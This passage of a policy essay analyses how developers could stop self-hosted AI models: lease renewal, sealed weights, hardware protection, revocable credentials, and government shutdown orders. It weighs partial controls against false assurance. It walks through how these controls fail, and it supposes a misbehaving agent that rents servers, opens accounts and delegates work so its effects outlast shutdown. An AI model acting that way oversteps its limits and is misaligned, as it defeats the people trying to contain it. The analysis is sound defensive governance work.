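The people who can still reduce the harm are mostly outside the developer's company. Makers of industrial controllers can fix the flaws that the model exploits, water utilities can install the fixes, and police can seize the copies they find. The developer has less reason to shut down its two hundred customers' copies, because an attacker who can download the leaked file doesn't need them. If the model has leaked widely, shutting them down mainly protects against people who have access to a customer's copy and wouldn't look for another.

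### What a refusal needs in order to work

Refusing renewal is the only one of the four powers that can stop a running model against the customer's will without getting a message through. It does so if five conditions hold at once:

1. The weights are sealed. A resisting customer with a readable file breaks this condition.
2. The lease is short compared with the time the harm takes. An agent acting on its own can break this condition, since it may need only minutes.
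3. The software fails closed. If it fails open, a resisting customer or an intruder only has to block the connection.
4. The hardware protection holds. A well-resourced intruder may be able to defeat it.
5. No other copy exists. Anyone who has copied the weights out breaks this condition.

The cooperating customer breaks none of these, but is also the customer that needs them least.

The developer settles the first three conditions at delivery and can check them in its own code. It can't check the last two, and a failure at one customer affects all the others because every customer has the same weights. If each of *n* sites has a probability *p* of losing the weights over the life of the model, the probability that at least one does is

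P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack has a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding at each customer's site, the chance that it succeeds at one or more is 63 per cent with 200 customers and about 10 per cent with 20. The 0.5 per cent is invented, and the calculation treats the sites as independent, although an attack that succeeds on one server would probably succeed on others of the same type. Still, a developer with a very dangerous model has good reason to supply few sites and choose them carefully, however good its lease is.

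Researchers have built some of the parts a strong lease needs. Gomes describes Keyfort, a prototype that gives software in a protected zone a trustworthy clock and prevents an operator from restoring an older state. It adds about 750 lines of code. Tests of migration between machines covered up to 16 kilobytes of stored state, which would be plenty for a lease record. Another prototype, TALOS, prevents an operator from cloning a protected program while moving it between machines.

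Combining such parts is harder. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) proposes a way to run small model add-ons in protected hardware. Its design accepts a machine once, when the machine passes attestation. The paper suggests, as a future direction, permissions that specify a version and a period of validity. The main difficulty, according to the paper, is keeping the software's identity, the keys and the users' requests consistent during an update. A developer that gets this wrong might cut off a hospital halfway through a request, or let an old version keep running under a new version's permission.

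### Effects that outlast the model

Once the model's output has left the server as a command, a message or a file, other computers can act on it without the model.

Suppose the developer decides at 14:00 on Tuesday to refuse further renewals, and the manufacturer's copy stops at 06:00 on Wednesday. By then the misbehaving agent has started a job on a rented server, opened an account with a software supplier, sent a program to a contractor and passed part of its work to agents running on another company's model.

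| What the agent did | Why it continues | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Started a job on a rented server | The server runs the job's program without calling the model | The company that rents out the server |
| Opened an account | The account is in the supplier's records, and anyone with the password can use it | The supplier |
| Sent out a program | The contractor has a copy and may have run or forwarded it | Everyone who received it |
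| Passed work to other agents | They use different weights, which the developer doesn't control | The other model's operator |

Stopping the agent at 14:00 on Tuesday would have prevented only the actions it took after that.

A contract can deal with some of this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a scheme in which a legal document gives an agent its authority, and each agent it hands work to gets a credential derived from its own. When the owner revokes the original authority, every derived credential becomes invalid, so the owner doesn't have to track down each agent. This works for services that check the credential, but a server that the agent rented with the manufacturer's credit card would keep running. The revocation document also determines the legal status of what the agent has already done, such as whether the manufacturer has to pay for parts the agent ordered on Monday.

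Someone then has to go through the agent's actions one by one. Gekker and colleagues divide the work by role. The organisation that runs the AI system (here the manufacturer) disconnects it from other software, the provider (the developer) isolates or rolls back the model, and the victim (perhaps a water utility) needs help detecting the attack and tracing its source. Most of the steps they list for providers, such as revoking access to an online interface or restricting what agents can do, assume that the provider hosts the model.

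All three organisations would need a record of what the agent did. The most robust mechanism in Ansari's ratings was a digital signature, which no user or ordinary operator can forge, on the model's calls to outside tools. A log of signed calls would give investigators a list of servers and accounts to check. The manufacturer would have to store the log outside the virtual machine so that a stop command can't wipe it.

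### Partial protection or false assurance

Gomes defends imperfect controls by comparing them to door locks, which are worth having even though they don't prevent every burglary. On this view, the developer should ask whether a control makes evasion harder than it would be with no control. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, similarly told ITPro that kill switches would not make AI secure by themselves but would set an emergency baseline that developers have to meet.

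Gekker and colleagues propose enforcing custody of the weights with a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that stores a model's weights, does all the computation internally and has no other function. It would have no operating system to attack. They expect it to make stealing a model and stripping its safeguards substantially harder, but call it "not a complete solution on its own" and estimate that it is several years from production. The module would strengthen the fourth and fifth conditions. It would not by itself add a lease, so a customer who misused a legitimately installed module could continue to do so. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security assessments to AI developers and could profit from the agenda.

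With ordinary customers, partial powers have clear benefits beyond limiting the number of copies and how long each one runs. A developer that controls renewal can bargain, for instance by offering the manufacturer one more day in exchange for its logs. Protected hardware can also give the developer evidence for a regulator. In the protocol by Cai and colleagues, the hardware issues a new attestation reflecting the current list of permitted users each time the owner changes it.

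The objection is that people will rely on the switch in cases it doesn't cover. Gekker and colleagues warn about this in security audits, where organisations may satisfy the checklist without improving their defences. The California panel wants developers of large AI systems to show they can shut down their models. A developer could pass such a test by stopping the copies on its own servers, and the public might then assume the same switch works in the manufacturer's server room. According to Al Bayan, the panel concedes in its report that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable.

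False assurance does damage if it leads a developer to supply more customers than it otherwise would. Suppose a lease prevents a share *s* of the harm that self-hosted copies would cause, and the developer installs *k* times as many copies because it has the lease. Total harm is then k × (1 − s) times what it would have been without the lease. If the lease prevents 60 per cent of the harm, a developer that expands from two hundred customers to four hundred causes 20 per cent less harm than it would have without the lease. At five hundred customers the harm is the same, and at six hundred it is 20 per cent greater. Nobody has measured *s*. It is probably high for harm caused by careless employees and close to zero for harm caused by states or copied weights.

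Customers might also avoid the controls. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposal for sharing AI computing among institutions, argues that a locally hosted model gives an institution less independence if it needs foreign authentication, keys held by someone else or a remote control service. A lease requires at least one of these. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes AI use to where nobody can oversee it. He cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. He also cites a US prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

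That evidence shows that people evade bans. It doesn't show that customers abandon a model because it has an off switch, and a leased copy in the manufacturer's own building looks more like the supervised alternative that Gomes wants. Driving customers to another model is also harmful only if that model is nearly as dangerous. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the best open-weight model scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined test of ability, against 56 for Claude Opus 4.8. A general score is a rough guide to whether a model can write attack code, but the small gap suggests that a customer who switches may not lose much ability. Under Gomes's own rule, chips that miss a check-in would lose some capability but keep working, which is milder than failing closed. That would keep more customers, but it has the same weakness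 as any throttling.

The evidence favours keeping partial powers and describing them narrowly. Ansari's ratings each apply to a named kind of adversary, so the same output filter can be adequate against a casual user and inadequate against someone who retrains the model. A developer could likewise say that its lease stops a sealed copy within 24 hours even if the customer objects, but does nothing about copied weights and may fail against a state. If a regulator accepted only claims this specific, false assurance would be much less likely.

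### What a developer could do instead

A developer without any of the four powers still has other ways to act.

| Option | Resisting customer | Intruder or misbehaving model | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer to switch off | Fails | Works if staff can reach the machine | Fails |
| Ask a partner cloud | Works if the cloud's staff run the machine | Works | Fails, except for copies on its own servers |
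| Ask a government | Works within its territory | Works, but probably more slowly than the customer's staff | Reaches only the copies it can find |
| Not ship the model | The developer closes the account | The developer closes the account | Less likely, because fewer people can reach the weights |

Asking the customer to stop a dangerous model requires no setup, and it is all Anthropic could do about the models it supplied to the Department of War. It suits customers with someone on duty who can act on a call.

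A partner cloud can act against the customer's wishes only where it runs the machines, as AWS does in AI Factories. Ansari relays an argument by other researchers that cloud companies are well placed to keep records, verify claims and enforce rules for AI. They could also help deal with what a misbehaving agent leaves behind, since many of its jobs and accounts would be on their servers. They have no such control over a server that a manufacturer owns and administers itself.

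A government, unlike a developer, can get a warrant and send police to the building. This works on a customer who resists, even if the weights are unsealed and the software has no lease. The California panel recommended that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to act, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Al Bayan reports that the order would stay in force while courts heard the company's appeal, and that the company would have the first responsibility to contain the problem. The panel would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. These are recommendations, and California's legislators could not propose bills based on them until 7 December.

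A state can order a developer to stop a model, but the developer can use only the powers it has. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that it remains unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Self-hosting makes it harder to settle what would be shut off, because an order to shut down "the model" could mean the hosted service, the two hundred installed copies or a file on a stranger's laptop. If the developer can't stop the installed copies, the state would have to order each customer to do so, and it has no authority over customers abroad.

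A developer can avoid most of these problems by not shipping the model. In July 2026, ordinary companies could use Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 only through a vendor's cloud, according to *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*. The developer of a hosted model can also close one account without affecting the others, though the Mythos Preview case shows that the developer may be slow to notice an unauthorized user.

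Customers whose data can't leave the building would lose out. Some would go without a model, and others would install an open-weight model that nobody can revoke. Gekker and colleagues see confidential computing as a way to serve such customers with a closed model, though the developer has to add the lease separately. The developer of the model that writes attack code might offer the manufacturer a weaker self-hosted version and keep the full one on its own servers. The manufacturer would have to use the weaker version on its most sensitive data, and an employee who wanted attack code would have to ask the full model, where the developer could see the request.
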